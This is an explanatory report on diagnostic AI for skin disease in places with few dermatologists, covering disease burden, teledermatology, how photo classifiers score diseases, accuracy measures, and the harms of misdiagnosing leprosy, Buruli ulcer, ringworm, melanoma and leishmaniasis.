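# Diagnostic AI for skin disease where dermatologists are scarce: accuracy, harm and safe use

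## Skin disease, scarce dermatologists and what the software does

Diagnostic AI for skin disease is software that analyses a photograph of a patient's skin, usually taken with a phone, and lists the diseases that best match it. Much of the early work aimed to tell harmless moles from cancerous ones. Health agencies and companies have since turned to clinics where frontline health workers (nurses, clinical officers, community health workers or general doctors) see every patient first and have little training in skin disease. The nearest dermatologist may work hundreds of kilometres away. Whether software helps in such a clinic depends a good deal on which skin diseases the patients have and what care they would get without it.

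### Which diseases, and how common

About one person in four has a skin disease at any given time. In *Global, regional and national burden of skin and subcutaneous diseases*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) estimate that 2.03 billion people had one in 2021 and that there were 4.69 billion new cases that year, since many people fall ill more than once. Their figures come from the Global Burden of Disease study, which counts skin cancer and burns under other categories and uses statistical models to fill gaps in poor countries' data. Infections still dominate in the poorest countries, but inflammatory diseases such as eczema and psoriasis have overtaken them in richer ones.

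Village surveys tend to find more skin disease. *Assessing skin disease and associated health-related quality of life* found a skin disease in 53% of 340 people whom dermatologists examined in rural Laos. *The spectrum of skin diseases in a rural setting in Cameroon* found one in 62% of 400 people in four villages. The disease mix, meaning how common each disease is among the people a clinic sees, can also differ sharply between two poor rural areas. Eczema was most common in Laos, at 22%, just ahead of fungal infection. In Cameroon, fungal infections and parasites were most common, and eczema made up only 4% of the disorders.

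Four conditions turn up again and again. Eczema is an itchy inflammation that does not spread from person to person. Fungal infections include ringworm of the body and scalp. Scabies is an infestation with a burrowing mite, which passes easily within a household; *Time trends in the burden of scabies from 1990 to 2021* gives an estimate of 206.6 million people with it in 2021. Impetigo is a bacterial infection that leaves crusted sores, and it often follows scabies, because scratching opens the skin. Of 186 people with impetigo in *Prevalence and determinants of impetigo in Ghana*, 161 also had scabies. (That sample included a prison and a school, so its overall scabies rate of 56% says little about Ghana as a whole.)

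Skin NTDs are the neglected tropical diseases that show on the skin, such as leprosy, Buruli ulcer, cutaneous leishmaniasis, mycetoma, scabies and yaws. Scabies is very common and most of the others are much rarer, but leprosy and Buruli ulcer can disable a person for life if treatment comes late. In *An integrated active case detection and management of skin NTDs*, Tchatchouang, Basing and colleagues (2024) report screening 61,080 people in Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana and finding skin lesions in 18.6%. They recorded 3,478 cases of scalp ringworm in Cameroon alone, but only 17 cases of leprosy and 19 suspected cases of Buruli ulcer across all three countries. More than 90% of the people screened were 15 or younger, and leprosy takes years to appear, so the survey probably understates leprosy among adults.

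Patients who come to a clinic are a different group again. *The NLR SkinApp* (Mwageni, van Wijk and colleagues, 2024) reports 478 diagnoses in 443 patients at dermatology clinics and regional hospitals in Ethiopia and Tanzania. Eczema accounted for 22.2% of the diagnoses and skin NTDs for 5.9%, nearly all of these scabies or leprosy. A health worker in such a place will see eczema every day but may go months without seeing leprosy, which is one reason leprosy is easy to miss.

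### Who treats these patients

In August 2026 Esther Freeman of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues published the SkinObservatory study, which surveyed dermatology leaders in 158 countries with 97% of the world's population. Practical Dermatology's *Global Study Maps Wide Disparities in Access to Dermatologic Care* (2026) reports that low-income countries averaged 0.37 dermatologists per 100,000 people, or about one for every 270,000. High-income countries averaged 5.05. On average 79% of a country's dermatologists worked in cities, and 21% of the countries had no programme to train new ones. HealthDay's *Considerable Global Disparities Found in Access to Dermatological Care* (2026) reports that the International League of Dermatological Societies and a division of L'Oréal funded the work.

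The investigators also estimated how many dermatologists are enough, using the countries whose respondents called access adequate. Their estimate was 5.63 per 100,000 people, which only 27 countries reach. This threshold rests on respondents' opinions, and the average rich country also falls short of it, so it is not much use as a target for a country with a dozen dermatologists, and the raw counts are more informative.

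Some countries are far below the low-income average. Mali had 10 dermatologists for 17 million people in 2015, all of them in the capital. Botswana has had about four in its public health service for two million people, according to *Evaluation of WhatsApp as a Platform for Teledermatology in Botswana*. Togo has more, with 24 for about eight million people, according to Icilome's *Au Togo, la télédermatologie s'impose comme une réponse au déficit de dermatologues* (2026). The Indonesian island of Sumba has around 800,000 inhabitants and no dermatologist.

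So frontline health workers see most patients with skin disease. Skin complaints make up 6–24% of primary care visits, according to earlier work cited in *Knowledge, Attitude, and Practice of Primary Care Physicians Toward Common Skin Diseases*. It is harder to say how well these workers cope, because few clinics check. In Mali, Faye, Bagayoko and colleagues (2018) reviewed the logbooks of a group of health centres for *A Teledermatology Pilot Programme for the Management of Skin Diseases* and found that staff had recorded no clear diagnosis for 54% of skin patients. The programme then gave two workers from each centre a three-day course and let them send hard cases to dermatologists online. Afterwards, the share without a clear diagnosis was 12%. This is a large drop, though a clear diagnosis can still be wrong. Faye and colleagues credit the course in part, and think the dermatologists'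 regular replies may have continued to teach the staff.

In May 2025, WHO's member states adopted *Skin diseases as a global public health priority*, a World Health Assembly resolution that builds on the same idea. It attributes most of the skin disease in any community to about ten common diagnoses, which local health teams could treat if they had essential medicines, training and support. The Assembly urged governments to consider telemedicine and training in digital assessment for remote areas. It also asked WHO to promote the data that developers need to build and test digital tools, and to prepare a global plan of action for the 2027 Assembly, though "within existing resources, as feasible".

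### Teledermatology, step by step

Teledermatology is the diagnosis of skin disease at a distance, usually from photographs and a short history. It can be done by live video, but "store-and-forward" is more practical where connections are poor. In this form, the photographs and history are saved until a dermatologist has time to review them. Greis, Maul and colleagues (2020) reviewed AI and telemedicine in Africa in *Künstliche Intelligenz zur Unterstützung der Telemedizin am Beispiel Afrikas*, and judged store-and-forward usually cheaper to provide and better suited to large numbers of patients. It also produces a collection of photographs that developers can use to train software.

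The Malian pilot followed the typical sequence. Faye and colleagues had trained 20 nurses and doctors to treat common skin diseases themselves and refer cases beyond their skill. For each referral, the health worker took one or more photographs with a digital camera, copied them to a computer, and uploaded them with a short medical history to a web platform called Bogou. An email alerted a dermatologist, who replied with a diagnosis and treatment advice. The health worker then treated the patient locally. Of 180 patients over a year, only two had to go to the capital.

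Each of these steps can fail. Replies took 32 hours on average, but the slowest took 20 days. One dermatologist and a single stand-in answered nearly every case. The photographs or history were too poor to diagnose six patients, and the dermatologists could not diagnose another five. Only four of the health centres had an internet connection before the project supplied one.

A service on Sumba replied faster. Adella, Ammah and colleagues (2024), in *Teledermatology to Improve Access to and Quality of Skin Care*, describe clinics whose staff sent photographs to a WhatsApp group of dermatologists. Half of the replies came within 50 minutes and 92% within a day. The Malian figure of 32 hours is a mean, which a few very late replies can raise, so the difference between typical reply times may be smaller than it appears. The Sumba clinics saw 10,384 patients with skin complaints in two years and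 sent on 307, or 3%.

Health workers sent 3% of patients' cases to the WhatsApp group, and faster replies would not help patients whose cases they failed to recognise as difficult. Among the 307 cases sent, the health worker's own diagnosis matched the dermatologist's in 57%, and in only 20% of the parasitic infections, a small group that included scabies. The other 97% were never sent, so nobody knows how many of those patients were misdiagnosed. Agreement rose from 46.9% in the first six months to 77.2% in the last six, which Adella and colleagues plausibly credit to the dermatologists' feedback. But there was no comparison group, and the staff chose which cases to send, so part of the rise could reflect a change in the cases.

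Photographs also don't show whether a patch itches or whether the patient can feel a touch on it, which matters for leprosy. Yotsu, Almamy and colleagues (2023) designed an app to address this problem, described in *An mHealth App (eSkinHealth) for Detecting and Managing Skin Diseases*. It prompts the health worker for the patient's history, lets patients rate their itch and pain on a scale, and works offline until it can upload the data. In a three-month trial at eight health centres in Côte d'Ivoire, the centres with the app reported 79 cases of five skin NTDs and the centres without it reported 17. The centres with the app also had remote dermatologists, who were asked to review cases regularly, so the difference can't be attributed to the app alone.

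A correct reply does not help a patient whose clinic has run out of the drug. *Strengthening dermatology capacity and competency in resource-limited settings* lists poor access to medicines and laboratory diagnosis alongside the shortage of dermatologists. The Sumba clinics treated patients free of charge, which many clinics cannot do. Lack of treatment limits software just as it limits a dermatologist, but software can remove the wait for a reply and the need for a dermatologist to be available.

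### From a photograph to a ranked list

The usual program for this job is a classifier, which takes an image and gives a score to each disease on a fixed list. A digital photograph is a grid of points, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue. The classifier is a neural network, which processes these numbers in many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on the results. The first layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour. Later layers combine these into larger patterns, such as a scaly ring or a cluster of crusts. Engineers call these patterns features, and no one specifies them by hand.

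Training sets the network's weights. Developers gather a large set of photographs, often many thousands, each labelled with a disease. For every photograph, the training procedure computes the network's scores, measures how far the score for the labelled disease falls short, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised it. After many rounds, the network gives the right label to most of the training photographs. Nothing in this procedure restricts the network to medically sensible features. If all the leprosy pictures came from one hospital with green walls, a green background would raise the score for leprosy. Wrong labels also do damage, because the procedure fits them as readily as correct ones.

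At the end the network has one raw score $z_i$ for each disease $i$ on its list. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the raw scores into shares that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the list has four diseases, with raw scores of 2 for eczema, 1 for ringworm, 0 for scabies and −1 for impetigo. The shares are then 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, and the screen shows eczema first.

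The shares add up to 100% whatever is in the photograph. A patient with hives, which is not on this short list, still gets four percentages and a top answer, and the answer is bound to be wrong. Developers can add an entry for "other", or hold back the answer when the top score is low. Both help somewhat, but an unlisted disease that looks like eczema may well get a high score for eczema. The formula also makes the diseases compete, so a child who has both scabies and impetigo cannot get a high score for each. (Some classifiers score every disease separately and avoid this second problem.)

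In the Ethiopian and Tanzanian clinics, Mwageni and colleagues tested an app that covered 29 skin diseases, but 42.3% of the dermatologists' diagnoses were not on its list. Hives was the most frequent of these. The app was a decision tree, which leads the health worker through questions about signs and symptoms, but even a perfect classifier with the same list would have been wrong on all of the missing diagnoses. The photo-reading version of WHO's Skin NTDs app has 36 entries, according to WHO Foundation's *Healing in Your Hand*. General-purpose chatbots that accept photographs answer in words, so they have no fixed list but also may not give a score for every disease that a tester wants to check.

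The skin colours in the training photographs also matter. Developers usually describe skin colour by Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-step scale from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which is deeply pigmented and almost never burns. Because the scale describes how skin reacts to sun, it is only a rough guide to colour. Greis and colleagues noted in 2020 that many algorithms were trained on pictures of white patients with types I to III. Redness, scaling and thickening can look different on darker skin, and the disease can also take a different form. In Africa, atopic dermatitis, a common kind of eczema, more often appears as small bumps around the hair follicles.

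### Three uses for the same program

The same classifier can advise a health worker, sort cases for a remote dermatologist, or answer a patient directly.

When the program advises a health worker, it offers a shortlist of possible diagnoses, and the worker takes the history, examines the patient and decides. The worker can press on a lump, test a pale patch for loss of feeling, or ask whether the rest of the family itches. Any of these checks may show that a suggestion is wrong, if the worker knows to try them.

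Sorting software works within the teledermatology queue, marking cases that look urgent or removing simple ones from the dermatologist's workload. Greis and colleagues describe one such project, PASSION, which set out to recognise five skin diseases in children that are easy to identify by sight and treat them by a standard procedure, so that the few dermatologists could spend their time on harder cases. They expected that 10–40% of cases would remain without a certain diagnosis for at least several years. The serious error is marking a dangerous disease as simple, because that patient may wait a long time for a dermatologist's attention or never get it.

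A patient who uses the software alone has no examiner to catch its mistakes. Greis and colleagues mention a Dutch consumer app for checking moles that had a high error rate, and they argue that AI should be used only for guidance, not as a definitive diagnostic tool.

In the SkinObservatory team's survey, respondents in 42.5% of high-income countries knew of some use of AI in dermatology, compared with 13.0% of low- and lower-middle-income countries (McTigue, Yardman-Frank and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Global Integration of Artificial Intelligence, Telehealth, and Electronic Medical Records*). Much of this use supported dermoscopy, examination of the skin through a lighted magnifier, in private practice. Store-and-forward teledermatology showed no such divide by income.

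### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose that a clinic tests a program on 200 patients, 40 of whom have scabies. These invented counts show what it might find:

| | Has scabies | Does not have scabies |
|---|---|---|
| Program flags scabies | 34 | 16 |
| Program does not flag scabies | 6 | 144 |
| Total | 40 | 160 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 34 of 40, or 85%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 144 of 160, or 90%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and so shows how far to trust a flag. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and how common the disease is.

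Raising sensitivity usually lowers specificity. A program that flags scabies at a lower score will catch more of the 40 patients who have it but also wrongly flag more of the 160 who don't. When health workers used the decision-tree app in Ethiopia and Tanzania, their sensitivity for eczema was 77% but their specificity was only about 70%, so they diagnosed eczema in many patients who had something else. For skin NTDs the pattern was reversed, with a sensitivity of 37.5% and a specificity of 92%, so they missed most of the cases that matter most. Overall, 44.5% of their diagnoses were correct, but this figure doesn't show how their errors differed between conditions.

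Top-k accuracy, which suits a program that gives a ranked list, is the share of cases in which the right diagnosis is among the k highest-scored suggestions. If the right disease comes first for 110 of the 200 patients and somewhere in the first three for 160, top-1 accuracy is 55% and top-3 accuracy is 80%. Top-k accuracy never falls as k grows, and a long enough shortlist will always include the right disease if the program covers it. Top-3 accuracy is a reasonable measure for a health worker who can examine the patient and choose among three names. It means much less for a patient at home, who will probably believe the first. For sorting a queue, the relevant measure is the sensitivity for each dangerous disease.

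Calibration is how closely a program's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the program gives its top answer a score of 80% in 50 cases. If about 40 of those answers are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 25 are correct, it is badly overconfident, and a health worker who trusts the score will too often skip a second look. The softmax formula does not ensure that its shares match the real success rate, even though they look like probabilities.

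All of these measures depend on a reference diagnosis, which is the diagnosis taken as correct in a study. It may come from a laboratory test, a dermatologist who examines the patient, or a panel that sees only photographs. *The Skin* points out that many skin NTDs have no reliable test, so an expert's examination has to serve instead. Mwageni and colleagues had two experts examine each patient separately, with a third to settle disagreements, and excluded 21 patients for whom no diagnosis could be agreed. Those were probably among the hardest cases, so the reported accuracy is likely slightly too high.

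Photographs are a weaker basis for diagnosis. In the Malian pilot, two dermatologists agreed on 38 of 40 cases, but they were judging the same pictures, and both could be misled by the same missing detail. Appearance can also mislead, as it does with yaws. In the three-country survey, trained teams found 3,085 people with lesions that looked like yaws, and blood tests confirmed the disease in 542 of them, or 18%. The teams deliberately included any lesion that might be yaws. Still, a developer who labelled all those lesions "yaws" from their appearance would train a program on mostly wrong labels, and a test against the same labels would score it as accurate.

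## What misdiagnosis does to patients, and how error rates turn into harm

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often diagnoses are wrong, not how much harm the errors do. Mistaking eczema for ringworm may prolong a patient's itching by a few weeks, while a patient whose leprosy is mistaken for ringworm may lose the use of a hand. Almost all the evidence on these harms comes from mistakes that doctors and nurses made without software. It applies reasonably well to diagnostic AI, because an untreated disease runs the same course whether a person or a phone misdiagnosed it.

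### Leprosy

The leprosy bacterium infects the cells that wrap the nerves. As the nerves fail, patients lose feeling and strength in their hands and feet, and then injure them without noticing. Antibiotics cure the infection in six to twelve months, but late diagnosis and later bouts of inflammation often leave almost half of patients with permanent nerve damage, according to *Roadmap towards zero leprosy, Pakistan*.

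*Individual and community factors determining delayed leprosy case detection*, a systematic review, gives median delays of 12 to 36 months across 12 studies. Studies with longer delays also reported more patients with visible disability. Poor districts may have both slow diagnosis and bad care, which could explain that pattern, but records of individual patients also link delay to disability. *Comprehensive measures succeeded in improving early detection of leprosy cases* reports that in Shandong, China, 92 of 231 new patients already had a visible disability at diagnosis, and 82% of those 92 had gone undiagnosed for more than two years. Patients without disability had significantly shorter delays. *Neurological features of Hansen disease* (another name for leprosy) describes three patients with several sets of medical records from the period of delay. All three got worse, and one went from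 a numb right hand in 2017 to a clawed one in 2020.

A false diagnosis of leprosy can harm patients through stigma as well as needless treatment. In the Indian state of Bihar, volunteers go from house to house looking for pale patches, and a doctor at the health centre examines anyone who has one. Wagh, Mugudalabetta and colleagues (2018), in *Does appreciative inquiry decrease false positive diagnosis during leprosy case detection campaigns*, sent experts to re-examine 196 people whom doctors had newly diagnosed in a 2016 campaign. The experts decided that 58 of them (29.6%) did not have leprosy. In 2018, after meetings with staff about improving the programme, experts rejected 22 of 94 diagnoses (23.4%), a fall small enough to be due to chance. The experts relied on the same physical signs as the doctors, so some of the disagreements may have been the experts' own errors. A false diagnosis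 meant months of unnecessary drugs, and Wagh and colleagues list isolation, discrimination and loss of employment among its effects. *Leprosy stigma in the healthcare setting* describes health workers in Niger who kept leprosy patients apart from others or refused to touch them.

Misdiagnosis appears much less common in Brazil's national records. Neves, Nobre and colleagues counted 7,477 misdiagnoses among 574,181 new leprosy cases from 2003 to 2017, or 1.3%. The settings differ, but so does the way of counting, because a register contains only the mistakes that somebody corrected. Neves, Machado and colleagues, in *Self-reported clinical history of misdiagnosed leprosy cases*, interviewed 162 people in the state of Mato Grosso who had started leprosy treatment before doctors withdrew the diagnosis. All of them had been unhappy with the treatment and had asked to be reassessed. A patient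 who accepted a false diagnosis and completed treatment would not be in the count.

### Buruli ulcer

Buruli ulcer comes from a related bacterium whose toxin kills tissue. It usually starts as a lump, a hard plaque or a swelling, then breaks down into an ulcer, and the scar can lock a joint. Capela, Sopoh and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical Epidemiology of Buruli Ulcer from Benin (2005-2013)*, studied 476 patients with laboratory-confirmed disease. The median wait before seeking care was about 33 days for patients whose skin had not yet broken, 60 days for those with ulcers and a year for those with bone infection, though the last figure comes from only a handful of patients.

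Patients who waited longer did not tend to have larger lesions. Those with lesions over 15 cm across had waited a median of 60 days, the same as everyone else. *Buruli-Ulcer Induced Disability in Ghana* suggests that late treatment may explain the large lesions among the disabled patients it describes, but Capela and colleagues compared delays between patients with large and small lesions, so their result deserves more weight. They think lesions grow for a while and then stabilise. If so, the harm from a missed diagnosis builds up mostly in the early weeks, so a wrong answer does the most damage to patients who come promptly.

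Wrongly diagnosing Buruli ulcer harms patients mainly because it can hide another disease. Toutous Trellu, Nkemenang and colleagues (2016), in *Differential Diagnosis of Skin Ulcers in a Mycobacterium ulcerans Endemic Area*, examined 327 patients with suspicious ulcers at a hospital in Cameroon, using laboratory tests, biopsies and photographs. Only 27% had Buruli ulcer. Most of the others had poor circulation or ordinary bacterial infections, but 19 had infected bone and 17 had tumours, and drugs for Buruli ulcer would not have treated a tumour.

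The share with Buruli ulcer also depended heavily on age, from half among children under 15 to 14% among people 45 or older. The most likely diagnosis could therefore differ between two patients whose photographs look identical, and a program given only the photograph cannot account for age. The laboratory test that could confirm or rule out Buruli ulcer is hard to get in much of West Africa, and *Integrated Management of Skin NTDs* concludes that some patients diagnosed by appearance alone probably get needless or wrong drugs.

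### Ringworm under steroid cream

Of the mistakes discussed here, treating ringworm as eczema is probably the one a rural clinic will make most often, because both conditions are common and both produce red, itchy, scaly patches. Steroid cream calms eczema by damping the immune response. It also damps the response to ringworm, so the redness and scaling fade while the fungus keeps growing. The patient seems better, stops the cream and relapses. Doctors call the result tinea incognito ("tinea" is the medical name for ringworm).

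*Unmasking Tinea Incognito* describes a 29-year-old woman in Yucatán, Mexico, whose doctors mistook a fungal infection for psoriasis. The infection spread to other parts of her body during several months of treatment with steroid cream. In India, shops sell strong steroid creams over the counter. *Expert Consensus on The Management of Dermatophytosis in India (ECTODERM India)* suggests that the problem is growing there, and recommends stopping the steroid at once and giving an antifungal drug by mouth for four to six weeks or longer.

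Nobody knows how common tinea incognito is. *Tinea Incognito Imitating Pustular Psoriasis in a Psoriatic Patient Following Immunosuppressive Therapy* gives a figure of about 40% of fungal skin infections but also calls the precise frequency unknown, so the figure is weak evidence. The harm to each patient is modest and treatable. But when ringworm is misdiagnosed and treated with steroid cream, the cream removes the scaly edge and clear centre that help both nurses and classifiers recognise it, which makes another misdiagnosis more likely.

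### Melanoma on the sole or under the nail

Melanoma, the skin cancer most likely to kill, is uncommon in dark-skinned people. When they do get it, it is often acral melanoma, which grows on the palms, on the soles or under the nails. Few people inspect these places, and an early tumour there can be mistaken for a bruise, a wart, a wound or a fungal infection.

The best figures on missed melanoma come from Germany. Garbe, Keim and colleagues (2026), in *Years of life lost in patients with a false-negative diagnosis*, followed 9,063 patients and identified 206 whose melanoma a doctor had first diagnosed as something else. The correct diagnosis came a median of 24 months later. They estimate that melanoma kills 38% of such patients within ten years, compared with 15% of those whose first diagnosis was correct. The average loss was 8.2 years of life, or 6.9 by a second method. Of the missed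 melanomas, 38% were on the hands or feet, compared with 6% of the others.

Some of this gap comes from how the investigators found their cases. In about half of the 206, a pathologist had misread a tissue sample. Such errors come to light only when the cancer returns, so these patients were already doing badly. In the other half, a doctor had misjudged the tumour by eye, which is closer to what a photo-reading program does. Those patients still lost an average of 8.8 years, with a wide margin of error. Oddly, patients with delays of more than five years did not lose significantly more years than the rest. There were only 27 of them, but the result could mean that hard-to-recognise tumours are also more aggressive. If so, a correct diagnosis would have saved fewer years than the averages suggest.

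Sondermann, Zimmer and colleagues (2016), in *Initial misdiagnosis of melanoma located on the foot*, found a similar pattern in 107 patients at a German university hospital. Doctors had first misdiagnosed 32 of them, nearly half as wounds. The median time from first symptoms to the right diagnosis was 365 days for these patients and 92 days for the others. Their estimated five-year survival was 63.5%, compared with 88.4% for the others. The hospital specialises in wounds that won't heal, so it probably sees a higher proportion of severe cases than most hospitals.

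African hospitals see these tumours later still. Doctors measure how deep a melanoma has grown into the skin, because depth largely determines the outlook. *Anatomical site and histological subtype as determinants of Breslow thickness* (Thomas, Bhana and colleagues, 2026) found that acral melanomas at a Johannesburg hospital had a median depth of 5.0 mm at surgery, compared with 2.2 mm for melanomas on the trunk, though there were only 13 acral tumours. *Survival Outcomes of a Large Cohort of Acral Melanoma Patients* (Tod, Esterhuizen and colleagues, 2025) covers 91 patients in Cape Town. More than half had tumours deeper than 4 mm, and 56% of the patients were alive after five years. South Africa's public hospitals don't offer the newer melanoma drugs, so once the cancer has spread, doctors can only relieve symptoms. A late diagnosis therefore helps patients less than it would in Germany,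 and an early one matters more, because surgery is their only real chance of a cure.

### Cutaneous leishmaniasis

Cutaneous leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease spread by sandflies, causes slow-healing sores and lasting scars. It is seldom life-threatening, but the drugs are toxic enough to make treating the wrong person a serious error. Rezende, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmacovigilance in the treatment of cutaneous leishmaniasis*, followed 139 patients at a Brazilian centre, and 66% had at least one adverse event. Most events were mild, such as nausea. Seventeen were serious, including nine among the 54 patients given intravenous antimony, the standard drug. The 37 patients who had antimony injected into the sore had one serious event, a death that the investigators considered unrelated to the drug.

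Injecting the drug into the sore seems to be safer elsewhere too. *An old drug and different ways to treat cutaneous leishmaniasis* reports adverse events in 34.4% of patients in Rio de Janeiro who had local injections and 93.5% of those on the standard whole-body dose. That dose can damage the heart, and *Cutaneous leishmaniasis*, a review of treatments, advises against it for young children, pregnant women and people with a history of heart disease. Brazil has recorded a higher death rate for leishmaniasis of the skin and mucous membranes than for dengue. *Intralesional infiltration versus parenteral use of meglumine antimoniate* suggests that the drug may explain this, but nobody has proved it.

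Local injections are painful, so a false alarm that leads to them can harm a patient. *The Skin Health Patients Diagnosed by AI* (2026), a promotional account from the WHO Foundation, describes Esther, a seven-year-old in Kenya who needed weekly injections around a sore on her cheek for eight weeks. Her mother could not bear to watch and stopped the treatment for ten months, during which the sore spread. When Esther's younger sister developed a different-looking sore, a nurse photographed it with WHO's Skin NTDs app, which offered several possible diseases. The clinic confirmed leishmaniasis in the laboratory before starting the injections. If the app had raised a false alarm, the sister would have had an unnecessary laboratory test, but without that test she could have had eight weeks of unnecessary injections.

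### Why there are no reports of injury

No published report appears to trace a patient's injury to a skin classifier in a poor region, but this is not reassuring, because nobody is in a position to notice such an injury. For a report to exist, the patient has to come back, a clinician has to make the right diagnosis, the record has to mention the software, and some office has to collect such cases. The German patients with missed melanoma waited a median of two years for the right diagnosis, even though Germany has a national registry. A missed case of leprosy may take just as long to be recognized, and by then the patient may be at another clinic.

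How much harm clinicians find depends a great deal on whether they look for it. Rezende and colleagues found a 66% rate of adverse events, ten times the rate in an earlier study of drug reactions in Brazil. They put the difference down partly to the toxicity of the drugs and partly to their centre's systematic recording of events.

If a clinic carefully follows $n$ patients and finds that none was harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about $3/n$, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no cases. For example, if none of 300 patients is harmed, the true rate could still be one in a hundred. A clinic that does not follow up its patients cannot put any upper limit on the rate, even if it receives no reports of harm.

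### How a good test produces mostly false alarms

Without injury reports, we have to estimate the number of wrong answers by calculation. The table does this for a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for a disease, used on 10,000 patients at each of two clinics. At one clinic 20% of the patients have the disease, and at the other 0.2% do.

| | 20% have the disease | 0.2% have the disease |
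|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 2,000 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 1,800 | 18 |
| Missed | 200 | 2 |
| Flagged wrongly | 800 | 998 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 1.8% |
| Chance of disease after a clear result | 2.7% | 0.02% |

The program is equally accurate in both clinics, but in the second one 998 of the 1,016 flagged patients don't have the disease. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of patients with the disease,

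$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)}$$

When the prevalence $\pi$ is very low, even a small error rate among people without the disease produces far more false positives than there are true cases. A prevalence of 20% is realistic for eczema or, in some places, scabies, but even 0.2% is a high estimate for leprosy. At the leprosy rate in the skin survey of Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana, about 3 in 10,000, only about one flag in 400 would be correct.

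For a rare disease, the priority is to improve specificity. Perfect sensitivity would find only two more patients in the second clinic, while raising specificity from 90% to 99% would cut the false alarms from 998 to about 100 and lift the positive predictive value to 15%. A second check by hand can do nearly as well. If the health worker tests each flagged patch for loss of feeling, and this check is also right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the program's, about 16 true cases and 100 false alarms remain. In Bihar, where leprosy was far rarer than 0.2%, volunteers searched for cases and a doctor then examined the people they identified. About 70% of the resulting diagnoses were right.

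False alarms also add up across diseases. A program that checks for ten rare diseases with 99% specificity for each could wrongly flag almost 10% of patients who have none of them.

### When a referral is worth making

Whether 998 false alarms are too many depends on what a false alarm costs and what the 18 true cases gain. Let $h$ be the harm of a needless referral: the fare, the lost work, the worry. Let $m$ be the harm of a miss, meaning everything the patient loses by not being referred. For a patient whose probability of disease is $p$, referring does an expected harm of $(1-p)h$, since it is needless only if the patient is healthy. Not referring does an expected harm of $pm$. Referral is the better choice when

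$$(1-p)h < pm, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{h}{h+m}$$

If a miss ($m$) is 19 times worse than a needless referral ($h$), the threshold for referral is a 1/20, or 5%, chance of disease. In the first clinic, the program is useful because a flagged patient has a 69% chance, above the threshold, and a cleared one has a 2.7% chance, below it. In the second clinic, even a flagged patient has only a 1.8% chance, so nobody should be referred. Referring the flagged patients there would do $998h + 2m$ of harm, or $1{,}036h$, while referring nobody would do $20m$, or $380h$.

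In the second clinic, this conclusion changes if a miss is more than about 55 times as bad as a needless referral (998 divided by 18), because the flags are then worth following. A missed melanoma may well be that bad, since seven years of life, roughly the lower German estimate, is more than a thousand times as long as a two-day journey.

Such ratios can change, though. A thousand needless referrals make the 18 patients who need a dermatologist wait longer, so $h$ grows with the number of people referred. The value of $m$ shrinks if the hospital cannot treat what it finds. The rule also requires a probability, and the program's score is a reliable one only if the program is well calibrated for the local mix of diseases.

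How strongly a health worker should suspect a disease before acting depends on the action. Testing a patch of skin for feeling takes a minute, so a health worker should do it at the faintest suspicion of leprosy. Sending a patient on a day's journey requires stronger suspicion, and starting a course of intravenous antimony requires much stronger suspicion still. A program with one fixed cut-off for "positive" can't suit all three decisions.

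### What the software should be compared with

The harm of a missed diagnosis is best judged against what would have happened to the same patients without the software. So far it has been measured against a correct diagnosis, which a clinic without a dermatologist would not have given every patient.

Where dermatologists are scarce, diagnosis is often late or wrong. In Tanzanian districts that took part in a leprosy prevention project, the median delay before diagnosis was 21.5 months, according to *Barriers to biomedical care*. It was 10.5 months in an area of north-eastern Brazil, according to *Factors associated with delayed diagnosis of leprosy in an endemic area* (dos Santos, Byrne and colleagues, 2024). Of the patients with suspicious ulcers in Cameroon, 58% had already tried traditional treatment, and half had been ill for about six months or more. One woman in *Experiences and perceptions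 on diagnostic delay of leprosy by affected people*, a study from Colombia, went through two or three years of examinations. Doctors suspected syphilis and ordered tests for her husband too, and he began to distrust her. Compared with such care, a program that misses 40% of leprosy cases could still be a large improvement, even if a dermatologist would have missed only 10%.

A trial can include this comparison. *The Early Detection and Case Management of Skin Diseases* (Yotsu, Itoh and colleagues, 2022) sets out the plan for the eSkinHealth trial in Côte d'Ivoire. Health workers in both groups received training in skin disease, and the control group then diagnosed patients as usual under national guidelines. Training alone therefore could not explain a difference between the groups. However, the main outcome was the number of cases diagnosed and managed, which can also rise because more diagnoses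 are false.

There is a serious reply to the argument from bad alternatives. A patient who hears "I don't know" may keep looking, while a patient who gets a confident wrong answer may stop. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that 100 people with leprosy visit a clinic. Without software, the health worker recognises 30 of them, and half of the other 70 keep looking and get the right diagnosis within a year, which makes 65. With software, the worker recognises 60. The other 40 go home with the name of some harmless disease, and only four of them keep looking, which makes 64. The software has doubled detection at the first visit and found one patient fewer by the end of the year. (The 60 do get treatment sooner, which may save some of their nerves.)

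The German melanoma studies support the idea that a wrong diagnosis can delay the right one. Garbe and colleagues note that when a doctor judges a tumour harmless by eye, the right diagnosis usually comes only after the patient notices a further change and returns. Those doctors had no software, so health workers can give confident wrong answers without it. In *Exploring the experiences of leprosy stigma among patients and healthcare workers*, also from Colombia, many patients were first treated for fungal infection, eczema, psoriasis or allergy, and most got the right diagnosis only when they began to lose feeling in their hands or feet. A wrong answer from software makes little difference if the health worker would have settled on a wrong diagnosis anyway. The danger is greatest when the worker would otherwise have admitted doubt and referred the patient, so any trial should check whether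 workers refer fewer patients when they use the software.

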